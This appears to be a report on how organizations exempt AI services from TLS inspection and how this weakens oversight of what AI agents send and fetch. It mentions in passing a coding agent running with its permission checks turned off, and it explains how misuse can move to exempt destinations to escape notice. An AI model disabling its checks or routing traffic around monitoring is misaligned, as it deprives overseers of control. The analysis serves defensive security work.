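# How Trust in AI Services Weakens Oversight of Their Traffic

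## How encrypted traffic is watched, and where an AI agent leaves records

Most large organizations keep some watch on the traffic leaving their networks, looking for malware, confidential data, and staff using services they shouldn't. *Now Available*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists intrusion detection, troubleshooting and fraud monitoring among enterprises' uses for monitoring tools. NIST was writing about data centers that a company runs itself, but the same motives apply to outbound traffic.

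Most of an organization's network traffic is now encrypted, so the organization has to either decrypt it at a point it controls or rely on what it can see without decrypting. Many organizations decrypt traffic by default but exempt services they trust, which now include AI services. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, also increasingly work on machines that belong to the provider, the company that runs an AI or cloud service and receives its traffic. Because of these exemptions and the move to the provider's machines, an organization can lose track of what an agent did on its behalf.

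### What TLS hides and what still shows

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol that encrypts "https" connections. When a program on a laptop connects to a server, the two agree on keys and use them to encrypt what they send each other. No one carrying the traffic between them, including the employer's network team, can read it. Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, the manual for its corporate traffic filter Gateway, lists the full web address, headers and body of each request as hidden without decryption. An administrator might learn that a laptop contacted a file-sharing site, but not which file it sent.

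Much of an encrypted connection is still visible. The first message normally carries the destination's name in plain text. The device has usually looked up that name first, often without encryption, and every packet carries an address. Whoever carries the packets can also time and count them. According to Cloudflare's *Enable TLS decryption (optional)*, a company that leaves decryption off can still write rules based on the user's identity, the state of the device, the address and the destination name.

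The name may not stay visible. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), a standard published in March 2026, specifies a way to encrypt that first message too. An observer would still learn which hosting company the connection went to, and may be able to work out the name from the name lookup or the address. Cloudflare and Microsoft both list the extension as incompatible with their inspection products, which need the name to work.

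### How a company reads its own encrypted traffic

TLS inspection means decrypting a connection at a company-controlled point, checking the contents, and encrypting it again. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) defines it in much the same words for incoming traffic, and commercial products do it to outgoing traffic as well. It depends on certificates, the signed files with which servers prove that they own their names. A device accepts a certificate if an authority it already trusts has signed it. That gives the company its opening:

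1. The company sets up a certificate authority of its own and installs that authority's root certificate on every device it manages. Those devices will now accept any certificate that the company signs. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions for Transport Layer Security inspection* tells administrators to cover all client devices.
2. An employee's program tries to connect to, say, a cloud drive. The company's network sends the connection to a proxy, a server that stands in the middle. The proxy produces a certificate in the drive's name, the program accepts it, and the encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which can read everything in it.
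3. The proxy checks the contents against the company's rules. It might look for malware, customer records or a forbidden upload. Microsoft includes "prompt policies" among the controls that depend on this step, so rules about what people may send to an AI service need it too.
4. The proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real drive, encrypts the request again and sends it on, as Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes. The reply comes back the same way.

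Step 2 fails with some programs because they use certificate pinning, which means they accept only the security certificates their developers built them to accept. They reject the proxy's substitute even though the device trusts it, and the connection breaks. Developers pin certificates to stop criminals from intercepting traffic, but the app can't distinguish an employer's proxy from a criminal's. Most mobile applications use pinning, according to Cloudflare's manual.

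A company can either block a pinned app or let its traffic through unread. Akamai, another security vendor, offers this choice in its *Bypass list* and lets the traffic through by default. The destinations on its list include parts of Dropbox, Apple and Google's sign-in service. Microsoft maintains a similar list that includes WhatsApp, Signal and Zoom. An inspection exemption is a rule that lets traffic to named destinations pass without decryption or checking. Pinning forces some exemptions on a company, and the company chooses others, often on a vendor's advice.

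### Allowing, exempting and not logging

A company makes three separate decisions about a destination, and they are easily confused. The first is whether its devices may reach the destination at all, and an allowlist is the list of destinations they may reach. The second is whether to exempt the traffic from inspection, and the third is whether to record that the traffic passed.

Allowlisting a service does not by itself exempt its traffic from inspection. Anthropic's network instructions for Claude Code, its coding agent, list addresses for companies to allowlist. According to the same instructions, TLS-inspection proxies work without further configuration if the company's root certificate is installed on the machine and the software can read it there. A company can therefore allow Claude Code and still decrypt its traffic. An administrator who treats the allowlist as a list of inspection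 exemptions gives up more oversight than Anthropic asked for.

In Check Point's *HTTPS Inspection Policy*, each rule has separate settings for whether to inspect or bypass traffic and whether to log it. The log of bypassed traffic is off by default for every rule. When turned on, it records one entry per browsing session rather than one per request. Each entry gives the user, the destination, the destination's category and the rule that matched. Rules that exempt a particular program never produce entries in this log.

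Cloudflare's *Gateway activity logs* explains that Gateway logs every event by default, though an administrator can choose to log only blocked requests or nothing. For an exempted connection, the log shows the destination's name in place of the request details. Check Point's bypass log, by contrast, records nothing about an exempted connection unless someone turns the setting on.

Cloudflare Gateway can inspect a request without keeping its contents. Its logs leave out the body, apart from the first 512 bytes of requests that end in an error, which Cloudflare holds for 30 days for its own troubleshooting. For a fully inspected request, the log records the full address, the time, the user and device, the name of any data-protection rule the request triggered, and perhaps the name and size of a file. A filter scans the text of a prompt, but that text isn't in the log afterwards. It would be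 hard to reconstruct an agent's afternoon from this log, even if no traffic were exempt from inspection.

### Agents and the tools they call

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act over several steps, with the result of each step going back to the model before it picks the next. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests for software to do something, such as read a file or search the web. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the model returning a structured call with the tool's name and inputs, which other software carries out before sending back the result.

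Where that other software runs matters for monitoring. A local tool runs on the customer's machines and a hosted tool runs on the provider's. This distinction is fairly standard across the industry, though the terms vary. Anthropic calls them client tools and server tools. Shell commands and text editing run in the customer's application, while web search, web page retrieval and a Python sandbox run on Anthropic's infrastructure. OpenAI also separates hosted tools from tools that run in the customer's environment in its developer documentation, and Mistral, the French AI company, notes that custom functions execute locally.

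A connector links the model to an outside service such as a cloud drive, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. The user sets it up from an app on a laptop, but the laptop usually doesn't connect to the drive itself. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, the connection starts from Anthropic's cloud in every version of the product, including the desktop app.

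### Four places where a record can exist

An observation point is a place where someone can record activity. An agent's work passes through up to four of these points: the device, the network, the provider, and the outside service that a tool reaches.

The device is the best place to learn which program did something. On Windows, a monitoring component named Sysmon can log each connection with its addresses, ports and the program responsible. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, and Microsoft's event documentation lists connection logging as off by default. These entries don't record what the connection carried. The agent software on the device can provide a better record for local tools, since it executes those calls and could log each one.

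A company can record names, times, volumes and users for any traffic that crosses its network gateway, but it can check the contents only where inspection applies.

The provider needs the prompt in readable form to run the model on it, so it can record prompts, replies, tool calls and the results from hosted tools. It may not keep any of this, and for some customers it has committed not to store prompts and responses after processing a request.

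The outside service can record the request and the account behind it, but usually not the reason for it. The service also sets its own rules for keeping records. Anthropic's *Server tools* cautions that a website may keep details contained in the address of a page the model fetches, even when the customer has arranged for Anthropic to store nothing.

### An agent that reconciles invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent on her laptop to match this month's invoices against the company's purchase orders. The model requests the invoice file, and a local tool reads it from the laptop's disk. The agent software sends the contents to the model over an encrypted connection to the provider. One supplier seems to have changed its name, so the model runs a hosted web search to check. It then opens the company's cloud drive through a connector, finds the purchase orders, and sends back a list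 of invoices that don't match.

The table assumes that the company manages the laptop, that the drive is an ordinary public cloud service, and that logging is on wherever possible. It shows what each observation point could capture, which will often be more than anyone keeps.

| Step | Device | Network, traffic inspected | Network, provider exempt | Provider | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
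| Read the invoice file (local tool) | The program that ran; the file, if the company audits file access | Nothing from the read itself | Nothing from the read itself | The tool call asking for the file | Not involved |
| Send the contents to the model | The program that connected, the address and the time | The prompt, the invoice data and the reply, readable as they pass | The provider's name, the user, the time and the volume | The prompt, the invoice data and the reply | Not involved |
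| Search the web (hosted tool) | No connection to the search service | No connection to the search service; the query and results only as the provider reports them in its reply | Nothing that separates it from the model call | The query and the results | A search request from the provider |
| Open the cloud drive (connector) | No connection to the drive | No connection to the drive; the call and its result only as far as the provider's reply includes them | Nothing that separates it from the model call | The call and the files that came back | The files opened, the time and the account used |

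The exemption weakens the company's oversight most in the second row. With inspection, a rule against sending bank details to outside services could have stopped the invoice data at the gateway. Without inspection, the company knows only how much data the clerk's laptop exchanged with an AI provider at 2:15 p.m.

For the last two rows, ending the exemption would not restore the missing traffic, because an inspection proxy can decrypt only connections that pass through it. The search ran between the provider and a search service, and the purchase orders traveled between the drive and the provider, so neither connection touched the company's network. Anthropic's connector instructions confirm this routing: if a company's firewall blocks outside access to a server, the connector can't reach it, even when the user can open the same server from her own machine.

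An inspecting company does get the provider's account of those steps, to the extent that the reply contains one. For search, the account is fairly good. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the query, the address and title of each result, and the passages that the model cites. The full text of the pages comes back encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back unread on the next turn. Developers can set the newest version to leave out records of searches whose results were processed by code on Anthropic's side, but it includes them by default. The account is useful and may well be accurate, but the company has no traffic of its own to check it against.

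The drive's log is the obvious independent check. The request arrives from the provider's addresses, normally under the clerk's own permissions. But if the company set up the connector with a shared key, everyone who uses it reaches the drive with the same credential, and the log may not show whether the clerk or a colleague made a given request.

Some connectors and agent sessions work differently. An MCP server running on the user's own laptop uses the local network, so its outbound traffic can pass through the proxy. For a connector to reach a server inside the company's private network, the firewall must admit requests from Anthropic's addresses, and it can at least log them. A Claude Code session hosted by Anthropic connects to the customer's code repositories from Anthropic's machines, while one in a self-hosted environment normally connects from inside the customer's network. The company's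 gateway would therefore have a record of the repository traffic only for the self-hosted session, even if both sessions did the same job.

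## The argument: what a trusted destination does and does not tell you

An administrator who exempts a well-known service from inspection is usually relying on reputational trust. She treats the traffic as safe because of who owns its destination, not because of what it contains. The argument against doing this is short:

1. A reputation belongs to the owner of a destination.
2. The people and programs with accounts there decide much of what the traffic contains.
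3. An inspection exemption removes the company's check on those contents.
4. So the company will notice misuse by account holders less often.

The argument works even if the owner is honest and competent, and it applies to file storage and email as well as to AI. But its premises hold better for some services than for others.

### Testing the premises

The reputation of a service's owner is evidence about the service's traffic. A large provider has a security team and a business to lose, and it can suspend accounts that break its rules, so a request to its service is probably less likely to be illicit than a request to an unknown site. But this is evidence only about the rate of misuse, and a busy service with a very low rate can still carry a lot of misuse.

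If a server only distributes software updates, its owner writes everything a visitor can download, so trusting the owner comes close to trusting the contents. The provider of an AI service has less control over the contents, because customers write the prompts and attach the files, and the provider's model writes its replies in response to material the provider didn't choose.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a fraudulent email invitation to an "OpenAI Partner Summit 2026" that came from a genuine Zoom address and linked to genuine Zoom pages. Zoom deserved its reputation, but that did not help the recipient, because a fraudster had written the invitation. AI services have had the same problem. Microsoft found malware, which it named SesameOp, relaying commands through an OpenAI service. An exemption by destination name also covers every account there, including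 an employee's personal account and a stranger's.

A company that stops checking the contents of its traffic can still see names, times and volumes. In *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (2022), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to keep analyzing such data for traffic they don't decrypt. A 40-gigabyte upload at midnight would stand out in this data, but a paragraph of customer records in a prompt wouldn't. If a company's only rule is to scan downloads for malware, it loses almost nothing by not reading its staff's prompts.

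The provider may catch some misuse that the company misses, but it applies its own rules. It might recognize a request to write malware, but it has no way of knowing that the company forbids sending suppliers' bank details to outside services. The company may be the only party that would recognize a breach of its own policy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are all assumed. A company's staff and software send 1,000,000 requests a day to a trusted AI service and 10,000 to sites the company knows nothing about. Each group of requests includes 20 illicit ones, such as uploads of customer records. The company inspects every request with a detector that catches 80% of illicit requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones.

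| | Trusted AI service | Unknown sites |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Illicit requests | 20 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 1.6% | about 62% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but misuse is a hundred times rarer at the trusted service. Let *r* be the share of requests that are illicit, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. Then:

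share of alerts that are correct = (*r* × *d*) / (*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With *d* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.001, an *r* of 0.00002 gives 1.6% and an *r* of 0.002 gives 62%.

Security researchers have long known about this base-rate problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation producing 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions, the same rate as for the trusted service here. He calculated that with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even a detector that caught every intrusion would be right in only about 2% of its alerts. To be right in two-thirds of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He based this on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet tested it in computer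 security.

Suppose the company exempts the trusted service. Daily alerts fall by about 97.5%, from about 1,042 to 26, and most of the remaining alerts are correct, but detections also fall by half, from 32 to 16.

The loss is exactly half only because the example puts equal amounts of misuse in each group. If 2 of the million requests to the trusted service were illicit, the exemption would lose about 9% of detections. If 200 were, it would lose about 91%. In both cases, alerts would fall by between 97% and 98%. A manager who judges the exemption by the drop in alerts therefore learns almost nothing about the share of detections lost.

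### How real alerts compare

Fishbein's figures are the most recent on alerts from AI tools. They come from Intezer, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. Intezer (2026) describes itself in a press release as an "AI SOC platform" that sorts alerts automatically. A SOC, or security operations center, is the team that handles a company's alerts. Of about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools and agents.

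The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classified 94.1% of them as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the alerts automatically and escalated 5.4% to a person.

Intezer's alerts were correct far less often than the 1.6% assumed for the trusted service if only real attacks count as correct, but more often if risks count too. The comparison is rough, because most of Fishbein's examples come from monitoring on devices rather than from inspected traffic. In one example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware rule.

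Percentages of alerts also leave out activity that never triggered an alert. Fishbein points out that employees pasting documents into AI tools rarely set off device alerts, even though data can leave the company this way. Network inspection is one of the few checks a company has on such leaks, and exempting AI services from inspection removes that check.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, who had no product to sell, reports a similar imbalance. They studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility. About 0.01% related to successful attacks, 27% related to failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, where a rule had correctly matched something with an innocent explanation. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period.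 The facility runs a relatively open network for outside researchers, so a bank's figures might be quite different.

### Fewer alerts without an exemption

The example's count of 16 lost detections assumes that someone would have followed up on every alert, but often nobody does. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams couldn't keep up.

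Suppose the team in the example can review 100 alerts a day. If it picks them at random from all 1,042, it will find about 3 illicit requests. If the company exempts the trusted service, the team can review all 26 remaining alerts and will find 16 illicit requests, so by this measure the exemption makes the company safer.

The gain may be larger, because people seem to get worse at spotting threats when most of what they see is harmless. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which one group trained on simulated alerts with 52% true alarms and another on simulated alerts with 12%. When both groups judged a new set, the 52% group caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

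But the company can get most of this benefit by sorting the queue. If the team starts with the 26 alerts about unknown sites and then reviews 74 from the trusted service, it will find about 17 illicit requests. One extra detection a day may not justify decrypting a million requests. The larger benefit is that the unread alerts stay on file. If a customer's records turn up for sale in March, an investigator can check February's alerts, which wouldn't exist under an exemption.

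Better detection rules would help more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, the trusted service would produce about 10 false alerts a day instead of 1,000, and the detector would still catch the same 16 illicit requests. A hundredfold improvement is a lot to ask, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that a security center cut its analysts' workload by designing rules better, without losing coverage. Some of the noise in Fishbein's data also looks fixable. A developer's coding agent, while setting up its working environment, triggered one rule at one customer so often that it produced 55% of the alerts rated critical.

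### If misuse moves to the exempt service

The example so far assumes that people keep misusing the same destinations whatever the company does. But someone who wants to avoid notice can switch to a destination that is probably exempt, and the likely exemptions are easy to guess because some security vendors publish theirs. Suppose 15 of the 20 illicit requests to unknown sites go to the trusted service instead.

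| | Alerts a day | Illicit requests detected, out of 40 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything inspected | 1,042 | 32 | 3% |
| Trusted service exempt | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| Trusted service exempt, 15 requests move | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Everything inspected, 15 requests move | 1,042 | 32 | 3% |

When the company inspects everything, moving the misuse doesn't change the number of detections. With the exemption, the company detects a tenth of the misuse. The security team might see the drop in alerts and confirmed incidents as a success. The 15 extra requests would be hard to notice among a million others, so the gateway's records probably wouldn't show whether misuse had fallen or moved.

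The figure of 15 is a guess, and the true number would depend on who is responsible. People acting deliberately have a reason to switch to the AI service, unlike careless employees, many of whom probably use it already. Domain fronting is a precedent, since censors' reluctance to block large shared services encouraged people to send forbidden traffic through them.

Airport security is a useful comparison. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) concludes that trusted traveler programs, which screen enrolled passengers more lightly, can improve overall security even if some attackers enroll, as long as the resources saved go into better screening of everyone else.

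In the example, a company would struggle to meet that condition. The unknown sites receive only 20 illicit requests, and the detector already catches 16 of them. Perfect screening there would add 4 detections, but the company would lose 16 at the trusted service. An overwhelmed team that was finding only 3 a day would still catch more by exempting the trusted service, at least until misuse shifted to that service. The airport program is also safer than an exemption because the authorities vet the passengers themselves and still screen them at the airport, while a company that exempts a service has vetted only the service's owner and stops checking the contents of requests.

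### The damage inspection can do

Inspection can itself make a company less secure. This is a better reason for an exemption than alert volume, which is a fairly weak one because companies can reduce alerts in other ways. The employee's browser receives only the proxy's certificate, so the proxy has to check the real server's certificate and set up strong encryption with it. If the proxy does either badly, an attacker between the proxy and the server may be able to read or alter the traffic without the browser showing a warning.

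*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how often interception weakened connections. A browser normally names itself in each request, and each kind of browser opens a TLS connection with its own typical set of options. If a request names Firefox but the connection opens in a way that Firefox never does, something between the browser and the server has probably replaced the browser's connection with its own.

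The researchers looked for such mismatches in 7.75 billion attempts to connect to Mozilla's update servers for Firefox, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare's network during 2015 and 2016. They graded each intercepted connection against the one the browser would have made by itself. A grade of "severely broken" means that an active attacker could intercept and decrypt the connection.

| Where measured | Share of connections intercepted | Less secure as a result | Severely broken as a result |
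|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare (US) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Shopping sites, network proxies only | not given | 62.3% | 58.1% |

The last two columns give shares of the intercepted connections. The paper's introduction has higher figures for reduced security (97%, 32% and 54%), which don't match its detailed results.

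Much of the interception came from antivirus software on people's own computers, so the last row is the most relevant to companies. Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve corporate inspection products with their default settings. Eleven weakened security, and five introduced severe vulnerabilities. Many could do better with extra configuration, but on Cisco's devices, for instance, administrators had to choose the permitted encryption methods through an undocumented text box. Interception sometimes helped, improving 4.1% of intercepted connections at the shopping sites and 14.0% at Cloudflare, partly by protecting people with outdated browsers.

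These results are about ten years old, and comparable figures for current products are hard to find. *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018) raised similar concerns and noted that one flawed proxy could affect hundreds of business users. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) described an overwhelming consensus that interception significantly weakens connections, and proposed decrypting selectively instead.

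The web has improved since then. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) examined connections from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, to outside servers and found very few with known vulnerabilities. It didn't test inspection proxies, but a proxy that offers an obsolete encryption method does less harm if servers refuse that method, because both ends of a connection must support a method to use it. A proxy that fails to check certificates, however, is as dangerous as it was in 2016.

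US government advice treats inspection as a risk to manage. In November 2019 the National Security Agency published an advisory that, according to CISA, covered the risks of inspection and ways to reduce them. FedRAMP (2023), the government's security program for cloud services, summarized federal policy as neither requiring nor prohibiting decrypting traffic for inspection.

In 2022, OMB warned agencies against keys that can decrypt traffic across the whole organization, since even a brief compromise of one would defeat the encryption everywhere. It considered inspection riskier on networks that staff use for everyday work, where the devices and destinations are varied and keep changing. It saw more value in inspecting systems that protect sensitive data and connect to a few predictable destinations.

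By that standard, one rule for all traffic to an AI provider is too crude. An agent that runs on a company server, reads customer records and contacts three known services is a good candidate for inspection, more so than an accounts clerk's laptop that may use the same provider.

Inspection also puts privacy at risk. A proxy that decrypts everything can read employees' passwords, bank pages and messages to their doctors, and so can anyone who takes over the proxy. People put personal matters into AI prompts too, even at work. Inspection can also stop software from working, as it does with certificate-pinned apps. Microsoft, among others, cites such problems to argue for exempting its own services.

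These are good reasons to inspect less, but most of them aren't specific to trusted services. If a company's proxy fails to check certificates, the company should repair or replace it, because exempting a few well-known services leaves the rest of its traffic exposed.

### When an exemption is reasonable

The case for an exemption is good when the destination's owner writes nearly everything in the traffic, as with software updates. It is also good when the company needs an app that rejects the proxy, or when the traffic is mostly private and of little concern to an employer. An exemption can be reasonable for an AI service too, if the company has another record of the same activity and someone reads it. Agent software that logs every prompt and tool call on a managed laptop might be enough.

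An exemption is risky when account holders can send whatever they like, the service receives sensitive data, and the company has no other way to see what they send. This is probably true of many companies' use of AI services. The risk is greater if the exemption covers personal accounts, or if outsiders can easily guess that it exists.

A company that isn't sure how much misuse an exemption would hide could keep inspecting a sample of the traffic. In the worked example, decrypting the AI traffic of one randomly chosen user in twenty would produce about 50 false alerts a day and, on average, 24 real detections a month. If several months of sampling found almost no misuse, the company would have much better grounds for the exemption than the provider's name. It would need to continue some sampling afterwards, in case misuse moved to the exempt traffic.

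## What vendors advise and what organizations do

Much of the published advice to exempt AI services from inspection comes from the companies that run them. It appears in setup guides, change notices and troubleshooting pages, which administrators are most likely to read when an app has stopped working. Microsoft asks customers to stop decrypting its traffic altogether, and OpenAI asks them to stop decrypting its traffic if they can, while Anthropic explains how to run its software behind an inspecting proxy.

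### Microsoft's request

Microsoft makes the most thorough argument for an exemption in *Understanding implications when using network intermediation*, which covers its online office software, Microsoft 365, and the accompanying AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft tells administrators to treat this traffic as trusted and let it bypass their ordinary internet filters. The company is moving its services to a few domains of its own, chiefly cloud.microsoft, partly so that customers will stop treating them as a risk. Microsoft says that decrypting traffic to that domain brings "virtually no security gain" because the company already manages, encrypts and authenticates it.

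Microsoft also checks whether customers comply. It alerts a customer's administrators when 30% or more of the Microsoft 365 requests from one location appear to have been intercepted. The alert lists the affected domains, names the likely inspection vendor if Microsoft can identify it, and usually comes with guidance to exempt those domains.

In the spring of 2026, Microsoft moved some of Copilot's connections from office.com to cloud.microsoft. In a notice about the move, Microsoft (2026) told administrators to exempt the whole new domain from TLS decryption, packet inspection and network-level data loss prevention (DLP), software that looks for confidential data leaving the network. Microsoft wrote that it had identified no compliance considerations and told customers to review as appropriate. A hospital that relies on its gateway to keep patient records from leaving would probably have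 a compliance concern, because the gateway would not check the contents of traffic to the exempted domain.

Other Copilot guidance is less demanding. In a notice first published in August, Microsoft (2026) told customers to let users reach every address under cloud.microsoft, and declined to support customers who allow only some of them. A company can allow every address and still decrypt the traffic. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that uses Microsoft 365's mail, file and calendar services, Microsoft (2026) asked that proxies keep certain connections open for at least 30 minutes. It also linked to its general advice against interception, without explicitly asking for an exemption from decryption, and an administrator in a hurry might well follow that advice too.

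### OpenAI and Anthropic

In a passage about the ChatGPT app for Macs in *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps*, OpenAI explains that inspection can cause certificate errors. It asks customers to disable inspection "if possible" for all public OpenAI domains. Customers whose policies require inspection can contact support, and anyone locked out of the app can use ChatGPT in a browser.

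The request covers much more traffic than the problem affects. A company that followed it would stop inspecting ChatGPT traffic from every browser to fix an error in a Mac app. If the company can do without the app, OpenAI's workaround lets it keep inspecting that traffic.

Elsewhere in the same guidance, OpenAI assumes that inspection may continue. Some features of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding agent, use WebSocket connections, which stay open so that either side can send data at any time. OpenAI asks networks that inspect traffic to make sure their equipment doesn't block, rewrite or prematurely close these connections. A proxy that handles WebSockets properly can meet that condition and still read the traffic.

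The Mac error comes from certificate pinning, and OpenAI used to make exceptions. Lumia Security's *OpenAI Limits Data Inspection for (Most) Organizations* (2025) examines the list of certificates that the Mac app accepted. Lumia sells tools for overseeing AI use, so it has an interest in the matter. It found that in September 2024 OpenAI added certificates from two inspection vendors, Cloudflare and Zscaler. From March 2025, OpenAI also added certificates belonging to individual companies, including WellPoint, Walmart and Lowe's. Lumia assumes that this was to let those companies inspect the app's traffic, which seems likely. It complained that smaller organizations had no such option.

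Cloudflare's certificate expired on February 2, 2025, and OpenAI didn't replace it. OpenAI's *Resolving Access Issues for ChatGPT Mac or iOS Apps* warned business and education customers who decrypted traffic with Cloudflare that the apps might stop working on that date unless they added a new firewall policy. The policy presumably stopped the decryption, since Lumia found that Cloudflare could no longer inspect the Mac app's traffic. OpenAI later removed the remaining exceptions, and by April 23, 2026, the app accepted no company's certificate by default.

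Anthropic has mostly adapted its software to work with inspection. Claude Code can accept a company's root certificate, and if a proxy mishandles compressed requests, the customer can turn off compression in Claude Code. The proxy can then read the traffic, and the company doesn't have to exempt anything.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Science on a corporate network* gives similar instructions for a research app that runs on the user's computer. An administrator supplies the company's root certificate once for the app's connections to Anthropic and again for the software packages it downloads. Anthropic doesn't support the app's local connectors, a set of bundled research tools, behind TLS inspection. A company that wants those tools would probably have to exempt their traffic from inspection, though Anthropic never asks for this.

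### What an exemption turns off

*Adding domains to the SSL bypass list*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, warns that its data loss prevention (DLP) policies don't apply to encrypted sites on the list. If a company has a rule against uploading customer records and adds an AI service to that list, the rule stops working for that service, although it may still look active in the settings.

Fortinet's firewalls behave similarly. A Fortinet employee, cfirpo_FTNT, explains on the company's forum that the firewall treats an exempted connection as trusted and no longer applies its security profiles, the rules that check for threats and forbidden content. Using its own website as an example, Fortinet shows that the firewall also skips its usual check of the site's category.

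Administrators can exempt sites one at a time, by category, or by reputation. Fortinet's *Deep inspection* describes a "Reputable websites" setting, which exempts common sites that the company's research arm, FortiGuard, trusts. The guide doesn't name the sites, so an administrator can't tell from it whether the setting covers ChatGPT.

The setting has surprised some customers. SimranRana, another Fortinet employee, describes administrators who tried to block WhatsApp and found that it still worked after they switched to a custom inspection profile. The firewall must decrypt traffic to recognize some apps, but the setting exempted WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram from decryption because they were rated reputable, so the block failed. The fix was to turn the setting off. Administrators had to turn on a separate log to see which sites had been exempted.

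In *What defines a reputable website?*, a thread on Fortinet's forum, one administrator worried that the feature could poke "a very large hole" in his security. He particularly wanted to know how Fortinet handles sites that carry user content. A reply described the list and how it updates but didn't answer that question, which also applies to AI services.

Some vendor instructions don't make clear whether allowing access to an AI service also turns off inspection of its traffic. In *Allowing ChatGPT Access via Deep Packet Inspection Allowlist*, Netwrix tells administrators whose settings block ChatGPT to add OpenAI's domain to an allowlist in the deep packet inspection part of its product. The instructions don't cover whether the product still checks what people send to ChatGPT afterwards, so an administrator would need to test that.

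### Four reasons for exempting traffic

Vendors give four main reasons for exemptions: reputation, compatibility, performance and privacy. Microsoft's claim about its own domain and Fortinet's list of reputable sites both rely on reputation.

Compatibility problems occur when software stops working because a proxy decrypts its traffic. Fortinet notes that certificate pinning is one cause. WebSockets are another. Microsoft warns that many proxies either can't handle Copilot's WebSocket connections or disrupt them during inspection, so nothing may happen when a user clicks the Copilot icon.

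The performance argument is that decryption takes time and computing power. According to Microsoft, it adds more delay than a proxy's other tasks, such as checking a site's reputation. It can also force programs to give up QUIC, a newer, faster way to carry web traffic, because many inspection devices can't read it. cfirpo_FTNT points out that exemptions also save the customer's firewall some work.

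These drawbacks are real, but Microsoft doesn't say how large they are. It does say that delay often falls by 50% or more when users connect to its network from a nearby point instead of through a distant headquarters. That figure reflects the shorter route, so it doesn't show how much delay decryption adds.

Privacy exemptions from inspection usually apply to whole categories of sites. Fortinet's *Exempting hosts, URL categories, or service from deep inspection* explains that its cloud service exempts banking and health sites by default, because most users don't want an employer to read that traffic. When an administrator creates an inspection policy in Microsoft's product, the software adds an editable rule that exempts education, finance, government and health sites. A separate automatic rule exempts destinations that don't work with inspection. A category rule for health sites doesn't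 protect an employee who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis, even though the message may be just as private.

In their guidance for AI products, vendors most often give compatibility as the reason to bypass inspection. The table includes a Copilot deployment guide in which Microsoft recommends bypassing proxies and packet inspection.

| Guidance | What the company asks for | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
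| Microsoft 365, including Copilot | No decryption | Reputation, compatibility, performance |
| Copilot's move to a new domain | No decryption, packet inspection or network DLP | Compatibility, performance |
| Copilot deployment guide | No proxies or packet inspection | Performance, compatibility |
| Copilot Cowork | No short time limits on connections | Compatibility |
| ChatGPT's Mac app | No decryption of public OpenAI domains, "if possible" | Compatibility |
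| WebSocket features in ChatGPT and Codex | Proxies that leave the connections intact | Compatibility |
| Claude Code and Claude Science | The company's certificate in the right place | Compatibility |

In four of the seven rows (the first three and the one for ChatGPT's Mac app), the vendor asks for an exemption from inspection. All four requests cite compatibility, and only Microsoft's general guidance also cites reputation. These are only a few companies' documents, but they suggest that administrators make many exemptions for AI services without judging whether the traffic is safe, and may just be trying to get a tool like Copilot to load.

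An exemption hides the same traffic from the company whatever the reason for it, but the reason affects how long the exemption needs to last. A compatibility problem can go away when either the app or the proxy improves. Netskope's *Microsoft 365 Copilot (Corporate)*, for example, describes a workaround for customers to use until Netskope releases a feature for WebSocket connections. An exemption based on reputation has no such end point. If administrators record why they created each exemption, they can retest the compatibility ones after an update and remove those no longer needed.

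The reason for an exemption should also limit its scope. A problem with one desktop app justifies exempting that app, if the firewall can single it out, and perhaps only for the people who need it, but not a whole domain that browsers and agents also use.

### Why a domain doesn't identify the user

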